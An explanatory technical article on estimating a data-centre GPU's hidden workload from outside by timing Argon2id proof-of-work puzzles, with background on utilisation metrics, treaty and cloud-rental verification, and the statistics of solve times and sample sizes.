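# Measuring GPU use from outside with proof-of-work puzzles

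## Why measure a GPU's load from outside?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs thousands of arithmetic operations at the same time. This design suits neural networks, and developers now train and run large AI models in data centres that hold thousands of GPUs. An administrator of one of these machines can check how busy a GPU is almost instantly by reading a percentage from the driver, the software that controls the chip. An outsider has much less reason to trust that percentage, because it passes through hardware and software that somebody else controls.

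Outside measurement means trying to estimate a GPU's load without relying on the *operator*, the party that runs the GPU and may have reason to misreport its use. One way is for the *verifier*, the party that wants the estimate, to send the GPU a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing and time the answer. The answer tends to come late if the chip is busy with other work.

### The parts of a data-centre GPU

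The NVIDIA H100 has 132 processing blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, and each block contains two kinds of arithmetic unit. General-purpose cores, or CUDA cores, can run almost any calculation. Tensor cores only multiply small matrices and add up the results, but they do it far faster. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, reports that each block can complete 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle on its tensor cores, compared with 256 32-bit operations on its general-purpose cores.

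This work is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Most of the FLOP in AI work go through the tensor cores. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the FLOP in large language models. A test that uses only the general-purpose cores could therefore miss much of what an AI developer does with the chip.

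High-bandwidth memory sits next to the GPU's processor and holds the model and the data in use. NVIDIA lists the standard H100 with 80 GB of this memory and a transfer rate of 3.35 terabytes per second. The GPU connects to a host through a link that carries 128 GB per second. The host is an ordinary server with its own processor and slower memory. At these peak rates, the GPU could read its entire memory in about 24 milliseconds, while moving the same 80 GB across the link would take more than 600 milliseconds. Tests of where a block of data is stored rely on this difference in transfer time.

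Even the fast memory often cannot keep up with the tensor cores. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) calculate how much arithmetic a program must do per byte to avoid this limit. Their H100 variant has a peak of 835 trillion FLOP per second and a memory rate of 3.9 terabytes per second, which gives a ratio of about 214 FLOP per byte. A program that does less arithmetic than that on each byte it fetches leaves the tensor cores waiting for data. This is the main reason there is no single measure of how busy a GPU is.

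### Four things people call utilisation

The figure most people see is the driver's busy percentage. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the share of the last sample period during which at least one kernel (a program running on the GPU) was executing. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. The percentage doesn't measure how much of the chip a kernel uses, so a small kernel that runs without pause on one of the 132 blocks yields 100%. The guide also defines a "memory" percentage, which is the share of time in which something read or wrote the memory, not how full the memory is.

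Developers who care about efficiency prefer the share of peak FLOP per second that a job achieves. The common version is Model FLOPs Utilization (MFU), which Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, write as

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times C}{\text{peak FLOP per second}}$$

A token is a fragment of text, roughly a short word, and $C$ is the number of FLOP the model needs per token. In training, $C$ is about six times the number of parameters, plus a term for the attention layers. So a model with 3 billion parameters needs about 18 billion FLOP per token. An NVIDIA A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second. If it trains this model on 5,000 tokens a second, the job achieves about 90 trillion FLOP per second, and its MFU is about 29%.

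GPU use can also be measured by memory occupied, in gigabytes, but a model waiting for requests can fill most of the memory while every core is idle. Another measure is power drawn, in watts, which rises with load from an idle level that differs greatly between chips. The small NVIDIA L4 has a limit of 72 W, and Enskat and Wiesner report that it draws about 64 W when idle, so its power reading can rise by only about 8 W under load.

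Enskat and Wiesner trained language models on the AMD Instinct MI210 with different batch sizes, the batch size being the number of text sequences that the GPU handles together. The driver reported a busy percentage of 100% at both batch size 1 and batch size 128, but MFU rose from 1.2% to 44.3%, about a 37-fold increase in the rate of useful arithmetic, and power draw roughly doubled, from 72 W to 148 W. The MI210 is the extreme case, because the AMD counter behind its busy percentage works as an on/off flag. On the five NVIDIA chips in the study, the busy percentage did rise with batch size, but it was already 40–55% when MFU was still below 1%.

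Finer counters have a milder form of the same problem. Siavashi and colleagues ran a 14-billion-parameter model on an H100, generating text for 32 requests at once, and the counter that engineers usually read as utilisation showed about 72% for the matrix multiplications. But the tensor cores work on blocks of 64 rows, so 32 requests fill only half of each block and the rest is padding. Whether padding counts as use depends on the definition. MFU excludes it, but it would presumably still affect a puzzle competing for the same tensor cores. A utilisation figure means little unless the resource is specified, and outside measurements have this problem in addition to their others.

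### Who wants the measurement

A regulator might want to measure a GPU's load from outside, as might a state that has signed an agreement on AI with a rival. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the verifier's job into checking that declared large-scale computing follows the rules and checking that no large-scale computing goes undeclared. The second task requires the verifier to account for the use of known data centres and to find hidden ones. Measuring GPU load can help with the known data centres but not the hidden ones. Suppose an operator declares that a thousand GPUs are idle, or that they answer customers' questions at a third of capacity, but trains a new model on them at night. A verifier with its own measurement of the load has a chance of noticing that the declaration is false.

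The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the standard reasons for looking at chips when the worry is about models. Advanced AI needs a great deal of computing, and the hardware, unlike data and algorithms, is bulky and countable. Production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, separates what a state can learn about another on its own, for instance from satellite images, from what it can learn only with the other's cooperation. Satellites can show a data centre's building and power supply but reveal little about the computations inside, so checking those needs the operator's cooperation. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation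 today but could after about five years of serious effort.

The other verifier is a customer who rents a GPU by the hour, with the cloud company as the operator. The customer usually gets a virtual machine, a slice of a server that software presents as a whole computer, and has to trust the company about the hardware underneath. An H100 can be split into as many as seven separate instances. The customer may not be able to check even basic facts about the chip. AMD's *List of Available Metrics*, for example, marks power draw as unavailable from inside a guest virtual machine. Monfared and colleagues name several doubts that an outside test might settle, including whether the GPU is covertly shared with other customers, whether service falls below the promised level, and whether an older chip has been substituted for the H100 on the invoice.

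A renter already has the right to run programs on the GPU, including test programs, but a treaty inspector has to negotiate for that right, and the other side may refuse or attach conditions. In both cases, the main suspicion is that the GPU is doing more than the operator admits.

### Why the GPU's own counters do not settle it

The counters on the chip are good measuring instruments. Pedersen and colleagues estimate MFU by multiplying the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are active by the ratio of the current clock speed to its maximum. In controlled matrix multiplications, the estimate came within two percentage points of the true value after they corrected for padding. On live workloads, it revealed mistakes in the MFU that the software reported. One training job on 288 GPUs had reported an MFU of 54.27%, among the best in the company's fleet, but the counters gave 25.58%.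 The error was unintentional and arose because the software used a FLOP formula that did not fit the model.

All of this happened inside NVIDIA, on its own machines, where the people who read the counters had no reason to suspect the people who ran the hosts. An outside verifier cannot assume that the operator is honest. A counter reading passes through the GPU's firmware (the low-level software built into the device), then the driver, and then a host that the operator administers. Monfared and colleagues point out that a host with full privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log that would reveal the tampering afterwards. The firmware is closed-source and carries the manufacturer's signature, which makes it harder for an operator to replace. But the verifier then has to trust the manufacturer, which may be a company from the other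 side when the two parties are rival states.

The obvious remedy is confidential computing, a set of hardware modes that encrypt a job's data while the chip works on it and let a remote party check which software the machine started. Recent data-centre GPUs have such a mode. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that two parties who distrust each other can already use it to run code they have both reviewed on data that neither shows the other, for example to test one side's model on the other side's secret questions.

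NVIDIA's mode falls short in two ways for measuring load. First, it does not guarantee an account of how much of the chip a job uses, although Monfared and colleagues credit it with keeping workloads confidential and with some basic sealing of telemetry. Part of the reason is that the mode is meant to protect a customer's job from the server's owner. In the treaty case, the customer and the owner are the same party, so the mode helps that party hide its job from outsiders.

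The other shortfall is in resisting attack. The operator has the chip in its own building and can take as long as it likes. NVIDIA says its confidential computing mode isn't designed to stop advanced physical attacks, and Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who have broken such protection at low cost. Their paper argues for an alternative, so they have some interest in making the protection look weak. The UN board has no such stake, and it also concludes, more mildly, that confidential computing is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could mount.

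Baker and colleagues think that security features on the chip could eventually give the smallest margin of error of any approach, but that this would require solving open technical problems and perhaps replacing the GPUs now in service. The UN board found that experts disagree about whether hardware-based verification between states is feasible, with answers ranging from "two years and tens of millions of dollars" to "impossible". A verifier working with existing GPUs needs a measurement that works when neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted, which is the hardest of the four trust settings that Monfared and colleagues describe.

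### Proof of work, and the two families of measurement

The idea behind the timing tests dates from 1992, when the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a remedy for junk mail in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*. Before sending a message, the sender would have to complete a moderately hard computation tied to it. This would take little computing time for someone who writes a few letters, but far too much for someone who sends millions. The recipient could quickly check that the sender had done the computation. A problem of this kind, which takes a known expected effort to solve and little effort to check, is called a *proof-of-work puzzle*.

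Adam Back's Hashcash, which he described in a 2002 paper as a countermeasure to denial-of-service attacks, made the idea simple enough for everyday use. It relies on a hash function $H$, a procedure that turns any input into a fixed-length number that looks random. The solver has to find an input $x$ for which

$$H(x) < \text{target}$$

and no method is known that beats trying one input after another. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, the solver needs $1/p$ tries on average. With $p = 2^{-24}$, for example, that is about 16.8 million tries, and the checker still computes only one hash. Lowering the target makes the puzzle harder by a known factor. Cryptocurrencies later took up the same construction.

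Dwork and Naor used puzzles to make the solver expend effort, but a verifier measuring a GPU uses the time the solver takes. If the verifier knows how many tries the puzzle takes on average and how many tries per second an idle GPU of that model can make, it can estimate when the answers should arrive and compare that with when they do. The verifier reads no counters and relies on the firmware only to run the puzzle.

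Puzzles like these are the active kind of outside measurement, in which the verifier gives the GPU work and times it. They use up some of the capacity they measure, and the operator has to agree to run them. The passive kind uses meters that the verifier trusts and installs near the GPU, mostly on its power supply, to record what the chip draws during its ordinary work. Meters suit existing data centres because technicians can add them without changing the chips. The UN board notes that a tamper-detecting power meter can guarantee its own readings but nothing about the computation inside the chip. On the MI210, a verifier with such a meter would have seen the power double and would have had to infer from that alone that the arithmetic had grown 37-fold.

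## How does a proof-of-work puzzle reveal GPU load?

Monfared and colleagues developed several timed tests for GPUs that the verifier cannot trust. The test closest to Hashcash is a hash puzzle. The verifier sends the GPU a stream of these puzzles and records how quickly it returns valid answers.

### One round of the test

The verifier draws a *salt*, a fresh random value, from a hardware source of randomness. It combines the salt with a timestamp and sends them to the operator's GPU. The GPU has to solve the same problem as in Hashcash, but with the salt added to each input $x$:

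$$H(\text{salt} \,\|\, x) < \text{target}$$

where $\|$ means that the two values are joined end to end. Thousands of threads (strands of one program that run side by side) try different values of $x$. When one of them succeeds, the GPU returns the answer. The verifier computes the hash once to check that the answer is correct, and its own clock gives the time taken. That time includes the trip across the network, so Monfared and colleagues make a fixed allowance for it.

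The salt stops the operator from solving puzzles in advance and storing the answers. The verifier issues a new salt as soon as it receives a valid solution, so no progress carries over to the next puzzle.

If the GPU makes $R$ tries per second in total and each try succeeds with probability $p$, it solves puzzles at an average rate of

$$\lambda = Rp$$

If each try has a probability $p = 2^{-13}$ of succeeding, for example, a puzzle takes 8,192 tries on average. A GPU that makes about 13,650 tries per second therefore solves an average of 100 puzzles a minute.

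A single solve time depends heavily on luck, because the GPU may find a valid input on its first try or only after tens of thousands. The verifier therefore averages the solve times over many rounds. It chooses a minimum solve rate $\lambda_{\min}$ and accepts the result if the average time per puzzle is at most $1/\lambda_{\min}$. If the minimum is 80 puzzles a minute, the average must be 0.75 seconds or less.

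### Why the puzzle uses Argon2id

Bitcoin's proof of work uses the SHA-256 hash function, which needs almost no memory. A puzzle built on it would keep the GPU's cores busy but leave the memory free for other work. It would also be easy to solve on other hardware, since manufacturers sell chips that only compute this hash. *Egalitarian computing* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2016) estimates that the best of these chips use up to 30,000 times less energy per solution than an efficient laptop.

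Monfared and colleagues use Argon2id instead. It is a *memory-hard* hash, which means that anyone who tries to compute it with less memory has to do disproportionately more computation. The specification, by Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues, in *RFC 9106*, sets out the steps:

1. Argon2id hashes all its inputs, including the salt, into a 64-byte value.
2. It uses that value to generate the first blocks of memory, each 1,024 bytes long.
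3. It makes every further block by mixing the block just before it with an older one from elsewhere in memory.
4. When the memory is full, it hashes the final block into the output. It can also make further passes over the memory first.

For the first half of the first pass, a fixed schedule determines which older block is used. After that, the choice depends on the contents of the block just computed, so it cannot be predicted. A program that kept only some of the blocks would have to rebuild the missing ones, which depend on other blocks. For Argon2d, a close relative, Biryukov and Khovratovich report that computation grows by a factor of 1.5 with half the memory, about 20 with a quarter, and 344 with a fifth.

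In the tests by Monfared and colleagues, each hash fills 1 MiB (about a million bytes) of memory in a single pass. Every thread needs its own 1 MiB, so 4,000 threads would fill about 4 GB. The H100's shared cache, a very fast store on the chip, holds only 50 MB, according to *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (Elvinger, Strati and colleagues, 2025). Most of the puzzle's data therefore has to travel to and from the main memory, where a language model keeps its parameters.

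The small size also makes answers quick to check. Biryukov and Khovratovich cite a speed of 1.6 clock cycles per byte for Argon2 on one thread of an Intel processor. At 3 GHz, the verifier would check an answer in about half a millisecond. With 2 GiB per hash, the specification's first recommendation for general use, the check would take more than a second.

Argon2id is in some ways an odd choice for a GPU test. Monfared and colleagues argue that both special-purpose chips and ordinary processors are inefficient at solving the puzzle because it needs so much memory. This is plausible for special-purpose chips, on which memory takes up a lot of expensive area. The argument is weaker for ordinary processors, because Biryukov and Khovratovich promote memory-hard functions as a way to ensure that moving a computation to a GPU brings "little or no cost reduction". Biryukov and colleagues also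 optimised Argon2 for x86, the processor family found in most servers. If an ordinary server can solve the puzzle as fast as the GPU, the answers may not have come from the GPU.

The Argon2 specification suggests Argon2d for proof of work when there is no threat from timing attacks, which uncover secrets by measuring how long a program takes to run. Argon2id adds protection against these attacks, but the puzzle contains no secret, so Argon2d would presumably work just as well.

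### What fast and slow answers show

Suppose the verifier receives 80 valid answers a minute for an hour, and each takes 8,192 tries on average. Producing them must have taken about 39 million tries. Luck could change that number a little, but the operator can't produce valid answers without doing roughly that much hashing. If the GPU in question did the hashing, a fast run of answers shows that at least this much of its effort went into the puzzles.

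A slow run is much harder to interpret, because the GPU may have been busy with other work or may have been hot. In *Dissecting the NVidia Turing T4 GPU via Microbenchmarking* (2019), Jia, Maggioni and colleagues ran matrix multiplications without pause on several NVIDIA cards and recorded their clock speeds. The T4, a small low-power card, could hold its highest clock speed for only a few seconds. As it warmed up, the limit on its power draw forced the clock down, and at 85 °C a separate temperature limit cut the speed more sharply. The older P4, also a low-power card, slowed down in the same way, but four larger cards did not. A T4 with no other job running could therefore start a test quickly and then slow down.

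The operator may also have started late, used too few threads or set a low clock speed, through carelessness or on purpose. The verifier sees only the late answer in each case.

A rule can partly avoid this problem by making the operator responsible for the result. The procedure of Monfared and colleagues in effect does this by rejecting any average time above the threshold, whatever the cause, so the verifier doesn't have to diagnose a slow GPU. But an honest operator with poor cooling would also fail the test, so a failure is better treated as a reason to investigate further than as proof of hidden work.

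### A ceiling on other work

The solve rate can also give an upper limit on how much other work the GPU was doing. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the rate at which the GPU solves puzzles when it does nothing else, and $\lambda_{\text{obs}}$ the rate the verifier observes. Suppose that other work takes up a share $s$ of the resource the puzzles need. At most $1 - s$ is left for the puzzles, so

$$\lambda_{\text{obs}} \le (1 - s)\,\lambda_{\max}$$

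and therefore

$$s \le 1 - \frac{\lambda_{\text{obs}}}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

If the maximum is 100 solutions a minute and the verifier observes 80, other work took at most 20% of the resource. The true share could be lower, even zero, because heat can also slow the GPU. If heat accounted for 15 of the missing solutions and other work for only five, the true share would be closer to 5%, but the verifier could still conclude only that it was at most 20%.

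The errors from heat and lack of effort all raise the ceiling. An operator that solves puzzles more slowly than it could looks more suspicious, so one with nothing to hide has a reason to solve them as fast as it can. This makes the ceiling useful when the verifier doesn't trust the operator.

An error in the assumed maximum can make the ceiling too low instead. Suppose the verifier measured 100 solutions a minute on its own GPU, but the operator's GPU can reach 125, perhaps because it runs a faster version of the puzzle program. If the verifier observes 80 solutions, it calculates a limit of 20% for other work, but the true limit is 36%, since $1 - 80/125 = 0.36$. Baker and colleagues warn of the same problem in accounting for AI workloads, where an operator that runs its chips more efficiently than the verifier assumes gains uncounted computation. A cautious verifier would therefore set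 a high maximum by measuring it on a cool chip with the fastest program it can find, but honest operators with warmer chips would then get ceilings well above zero.

The ceiling also applies only to the period when the GPU was solving puzzles, so a result from noon to 1 p.m. puts no limit on what the GPU did at 2 p.m.

### When the ceiling fails

The derivation assumes that the puzzles and the other work compete for a single resource, and that the puzzles would use all of it if they could. Either assumption may fail on a GPU. A program can use all of one part of the chip and very little of another, so two programs may run together without slowing each other much.

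Elvinger and colleagues measured this to help data centres run several jobs on one GPU. In one experiment, they ran two copies of an arithmetic program on an H100. Each copy on its own used about 48% of the units that multiply 64-bit numbers. Together, the copies finished 1.87 times as fast as they would have one after the other (the maximum is 2), so each slowed down by only about 7%. If one copy had been the puzzle, the formula would have given an upper limit of 6.5% for the other's share, although the other was using nearly half of the units. With versions that each needed about 91% of the units, running the two together saved almost no time. The puzzle's slowdown gives a valid upper limit on other programs' use of a resource only if the puzzle fills that resource when it runs alone.

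The same team also ran a small language model, Gemma3-1B, on an RTX 3090 next to a program that did nothing but arithmetic. Generating text mostly strains the memory, so the two jobs had different needs. On its own, the model took 5.59 milliseconds per token (this and the times below are 90th percentiles, which means that nine in ten tokens took no longer). The team then made the arithmetic program more and more demanding:

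| Instructions per cycle issued by the arithmetic program (limit 4) | Share of the limit | Time per token | Ceiling if the language model were the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.59 ms | 0% |
| 1.18 | 30% | 5.75 ms | 3% |
| 2.06 | 52% | 6.00 ms | 7% |
| 2.90 | 73% | 6.24 ms | 10% |
| 3.45 | 86% | 10.74 ms | 48% |

The times are from Elvinger and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them using the formula above. The ceiling stays far below the arithmetic program's real share of the instruction limit, and it rises sharply only when that limit is nearly reached.

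A neighbour can also cause a large slowdown while doing almost no computation. When Elvinger and colleagues ran the model Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 next to a program that only slept, the time per token rose from 7.53 to 16.56 milliseconds. The sleeping program was holding registers, small storage slots inside the processing blocks, and parts of the language model had to wait for them. The formula would give a ceiling of 55% for this program, which did no useful arithmetic. That ceiling is correct, since zero is less than 55%, but the verifier learns very little from it.

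To correct for these effects, a verifier would need a better model of how programs slow each other down, and the slowdown depends heavily on which programs run together. *Mosaic* (Strati, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on an RTX 3090 in which a matrix-vector multiplication ran next to various matrix multiplications and convolutions (another common operation in neural networks), with each program on its own processing blocks. The slowdown ranged from 1.02 times to 2.15 times, which would correspond to ceilings of 2% and 53%. Mosaic's model predicts such slowdowns much better than earlier methods, but it needs a profile of each program, recorded while that program runs alone, and a verifier looking for hidden work has a profile only of the puzzle.

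The most important gap in the Argon2id puzzle is that it strains the memory and the general-purpose cores but leaves the tensor cores idle, although they do most of the arithmetic in AI work. The gap is probably smaller for a model that is generating text, because the model rereads its parameters from memory for each new token and so competes with the puzzle for memory bandwidth. Training usually does more arithmetic per byte it fetches, so it may interfere less. A ceiling from this puzzle is best stated as a share of memory bandwidth or of the general-purpose cores, not of the whole GPU. Monfared and colleagues designed a separate puzzle for the tensor cores.

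### What the renter and the inspector need

A customer who rents an H100 wants to know that the capacity is there. Fast puzzle answers show that the machine can deliver the promised computing power, at least during the test. Slow answers give the customer grounds for complaint, whatever the cause.

*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering rented computing power, describes a similar check. The buyer's side sends random tasks with known answers and a deadline, and penalises a machine that fails. The paper also considers giving the same task to several machines and comparing results, or asking for a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct. Such proofs are computationally demanding for complex tasks, so the paper favours random spot checks. With a proof-of-work puzzle, the verifier doesn't have to do the full computation first, as it would to prepare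 a task with a known answer.

An inspector has a harder question to answer than a renter. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the inspector's task as confirming that an operator "does not run prohibited workloads". Unlike the renter, the inspector needs the ceiling, with all the assumptions behind it, because the task is to show that something is absent.

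The test is most useful when the operator says that a GPU is idle. The GPU can then solve puzzles at full speed, and a rate close to the maximum leaves little capacity for other work that needs the same resource. The test is less useful when the GPU has legitimate work. Suppose the operator declares a GPU 30% busy with customers' requests, and the inspector observes 70 solutions a minute out of a possible 100. That rate leaves at most 30% of capacity for other work, which matches the declaration. But the rate would be the same if the operator had turned the customers away and used that 30% to train a model, because the solve rate doesn't show what the other work is.

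The inspector would need separate evidence about the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a way to combine such evidence, called *compute accounting*. The operator shows what its chips were doing, and the verifier subtracts the verified uses from the total computation the chips could have done. If too little is left over for a forbidden training run, the operator passes. The ceiling formula does this subtraction for one GPU, with the puzzles as the only verified use.

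Scher and Thiergart point out that declared and actual computing can differ for innocent reasons. Developers often recompute intermediate results during training to save memory, so a run declared at $10^{25}$ FLOP might have taken $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. Puzzles mostly avoid this problem because the verifier sets the expected number of tries.

### The experiments on the T4

Monfared and colleagues tried the hash puzzle on an NVIDIA T4. They first recorded 1,000 solve times at a difficulty of $2^{13}$, or 8,192 expected tries per solution. Longer times were steadily rarer, as their model of independent tries predicts. They then recorded 300 solutions at each of several difficulties and found that the average time grew in proportion to the expected number of tries.

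The paper is inconsistent about the puzzle's difficulty. Its section on experimental parameters gives about one valid hash per $2^{24}$ tries, which is 2,048 times harder than the $2^{13}$ stated with the plotted results. The lower figure seems more likely for the plots. The T4's memory moves roughly 300 GB per second, and each hash has to write 1 MiB and read about as much back, so the card could compute at most about 140,000 hashes a second. At that rate, a puzzle would take about two minutes on average at $2^{24}$ tries, and 1,000 of them would take more than a day. At $2^{13}$ tries, a puzzle would take about 0.06 seconds. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment or work out the T4's hash rate from the plots would need to know which figure is right.

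The main experiment tested whether other work slows the puzzle down. Monfared and colleagues collected 300 solve times in each of three conditions, all at $2^{13}$:

- The GPU ran no language model.
- It ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters that took up about 2 GB of memory.
- It ran Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters that took up about 9 GB.

The puzzles ran fastest with no language model running, moderately slower alongside TinyLlama, and slowest alongside Qwen. This order is expected if puzzle speed depends on GPU load, and it shows that the effect occurs on a real GPU with real AI software.

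Monfared and colleagues say the results confirm the puzzle's potential as a "fine-grained utilization monitor". That seems too strong for a comparison of three conditions. They describe the two models by the memory they occupied, which is a poor guide to how hard the chip was working. To infer load from delay, a verifier would need delays recorded at many known levels of use of a specific resource, such as memory bandwidth. Both models were also answering prompts, not being trained, so the experiment doesn't show how the puzzle responds to training, which would worry a treaty inspector most.

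Some of the delay may have come from a lower clock speed and not from competition for cores or memory. The card was a T4, the model that Jia and colleagues saw slow down within seconds under heavy load, and running a language model next to the puzzle makes it draw more power and heat up. This might not matter to a verifier that only needed to detect whether something else was running, since the other work would still cause the heat. But the delay would then also depend on the room temperature and the fans, so a threshold set in one data centre might not suit another.

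Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that they have not set formal thresholds or measured how often the test would misclassify an idle GPU as busy or a busy one as idle.

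## How many samples are needed?

A verifier can calculate many of the missing thresholds and error rates before running any tests, because the random variation in solving a proof-of-work puzzle follows a known distribution. Monfared and colleagues give the necessary statistics in an appendix and derive two tests from them, but they don't say how large a slowdown each test would catch.

### The timing model

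Each try at a puzzle is an independent trial with the same small probability $p$ of success. A thread that makes $r$ tries per second therefore finds solutions at an average rate of $rp$. Because $p$ is so small, the time $T$ to a solution is very nearly exponential, which means that

$$P(T > t) = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda = rp$$

When $M$ threads search at once, the first success ends the puzzle. The shortest of several independent exponential times is also exponential, with a rate equal to the sum of the individual rates, so the whole GPU solves puzzles at rate $\lambda = Mrp = Rp$. If 4,000 threads together solve 100 puzzles a minute, the GPU needs 0.6 seconds per solution, but one thread alone would need about 40 minutes. (A later passage in the paper multiplies $Rp$ by $M$ again, which would count the threads twice.)

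Solution times are exponentially distributed, so they vary a lot even on a GPU whose speed never changes. About 37% of puzzles take longer than the average, and 5% take more than three times the average. A GPU that has already searched for two seconds is also no closer to a solution than when it started. One slow answer is therefore very weak evidence about how the GPU is being used.

Adding up answers helps. If every puzzle has a fresh salt, the solve times are independent, and the total time for $n$ solutions has a Gamma distribution:

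$$S_n = T_1 + \dots + T_n \sim \text{Gamma}(n, \lambda)$$

If solutions arrive at an average rate $\lambda$, the time needed to collect $n$ of them has mean $n/\lambda$ and a typical relative error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 10% for 100 solutions. The verifier can also count the solutions $K$ that arrive in a fixed period $t$. This count has a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda t$.

### Two tests and a simpler rule

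Both tests in the appendix check whether the solve rate is at least $\lambda_{\min}$, the lowest rate the verifier will accept. The verifier also chooses $\alpha$, the probability of a *false alarm*, in which a GPU running exactly at the minimum rate fails the test. Monfared and colleagues suggest an $\alpha$ between 1% and 10%.

In the fixed-sample test, the verifier collects $n$ solutions and accepts the GPU if

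$$S_n \le \frac{\chi^2_{2n,\,1-\alpha}}{2\lambda_{\min}} + n t_0$$

Here $t_0$ is an allowance for network and processing delay. The $\chi^2$ term, available in standard tables, is the value that a chi-squared variable with $2n$ degrees of freedom stays below with probability $1-\alpha$. The test uses it because $2\lambda S_n$ has exactly that distribution. For 20 solutions and 5% false alarms, it is 55.76. If the minimum is 80 solutions a minute, 20 solutions should take 15 seconds on average, and the time limit is 20.9 seconds plus the delay allowance.

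In the fixed-time test, the verifier waits for a period $t$ and accepts the GPU if the count $K$ reaches

$$k_{\text{crit}} = F^{-1}_{\text{Poisson}(\lambda_{\min}t)}(\alpha)$$

The passing threshold is the smallest count at which the cumulative Poisson probability reaches $\alpha$. If the verifier expects 10 solutions at the minimum rate and sets $\alpha$ to 5%, the GPU must find at least five to pass.

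The same count gives a lower confidence bound on the true rate, $\lambda_L = \chi^2_{2K,\,\alpha}/(2t)$. Suppose 80 solutions arrive in one minute from a GPU that can find at most 100 a minute. At the observed rate, other work used at most 20% of the resource. But the 95% lower bound on the true rate is about 66 a minute, so the upper bound on other work is about 34%. After an hour at the same pace, that upper bound would be about 22%.

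The simpler rule in the paper's main text accepts any average solve time up to $1/\lambda_{\min}$, with no margin for random variation. An honest GPU running exactly at the minimum rate has an expected solve time of $1/\lambda_{\min}$, so its measured average exceeds the limit 47% of the time with 20 solutions, and closer to 50% of the time with more. The rule is usable only if honest GPUs run well above the minimum. A GPU that solves 100 puzzles a minute against a minimum of 80 still fails about 13% of the time with 20 solutions, and about 1% with 100.

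The simpler rule also handles the network allowance differently. It subtracts $t_0$ from each solve time and sets any negative result to zero, while the appendix adds $nt_0$ to the threshold. The two methods are equivalent unless an answer arrives in less than $t_0$, in which case setting the result to zero makes the GPU look slightly slower than it was.

### How small a slowdown can a test catch?

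Fixing $\alpha$ controls only false alarms. A test can also *miss* by passing a GPU whose true rate is below the minimum. Monfared and colleagues do not calculate how often this happens. The sample sizes and detection rates below follow from their model but do not appear in their paper.

The logarithm of $S_n$ is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the GPU's actual rate is below the required rate, the whole distribution moves up by $\ln(\text{required rate}/\text{actual rate})$. To keep both false alarms and misses at 5%, this shift must be at least 3.29 standard deviations (1.645 for each kind of error), which gives

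$$n \approx \left(\frac{3.29}{\ln(\text{required rate}/\text{actual rate})}\right)^2$$

| Drop in solve rate | Solutions needed | Time at 0.75 s per solution | Time at 0.06 s per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23 | 17 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 25% | 131 | 1.6 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 10% | 975 | 12 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1% | 107,000 | 22 hours | 1.8 hours |

The times assume a GPU running at the required rate. The first speed is the minimum of 80 puzzles a minute used above, and the second is the rough estimate for a T4 at the lower of the paper's two difficulties. For the halved rate, the exact chi-squared values also give 23 solutions. Cutting both error rates from 5% to 1% roughly doubles every number in the table.

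Small drops take many solutions to detect, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the drop. They may also be common. In the experiment by Elvinger and colleagues, an arithmetic program using 73% of its instruction limit slowed a language model by only about 10%. If a puzzle slowed by the same proportion, the verifier would need about 900 solutions to detect a neighbour using most of the chip's instruction capacity.

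The paper recommends at least about 20 solutions for the fixed-sample test, or a period long enough for at least about 10 expected solutions for the fixed-time test. With 20 solutions and a 5% false-alarm rate, the verifier catches a halved rate about 93% of the time but a 25% drop only about 39% of the time. The fixed-time guideline is much weaker. With 10 expected solutions, a GPU at half speed produces five on average, which is enough to pass, so the verifier catches it only about 44% of the time.

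The gap between the guidelines is surprising because the two tests are nearly the same. The total time for 20 solutions is below a limit exactly when at least 20 solutions have arrived by that limit. At a 5% false alarm rate, the fixed-sample test with 20 solutions therefore amounts to waiting 27.9 mean solve times and requiring at least 20 solutions. To match the 23-solution test in the table, a fixed-time test would have to last about 31 mean solve times, three times the suggested minimum.

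The T4 experiments used 300 solutions per condition. If the honest rate were known exactly, 300 would be enough to reliably detect a drop of about 17%. But the honest rate was also measured from 300 solutions, and the added uncertainty means a drop must be about 24% to be reliably detected.

### Getting samples faster

The statistical value of a solution doesn't depend on how hard the puzzle was. A verifier can therefore make each puzzle ten times easier and collect the same evidence in a tenth of the time, until network delay becomes significant relative to the solve time. A 3-millisecond error in the allowance $t_0$ is 0.4% of a 0.75-second solve time, but 5% of a 0.06-second one. Collecting many answers averages out random variation in the delay but not a constant error in the allowance. Monfared and colleagues report no figures for the variation in delay on their connection.

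The verifier could reduce the effect of timing errors by sending one salt and asking, in a single message, for 100 different inputs that solve the puzzle. Finding them would take about 6 seconds at 0.06 seconds each, so an error of 3 milliseconds would hardly matter.

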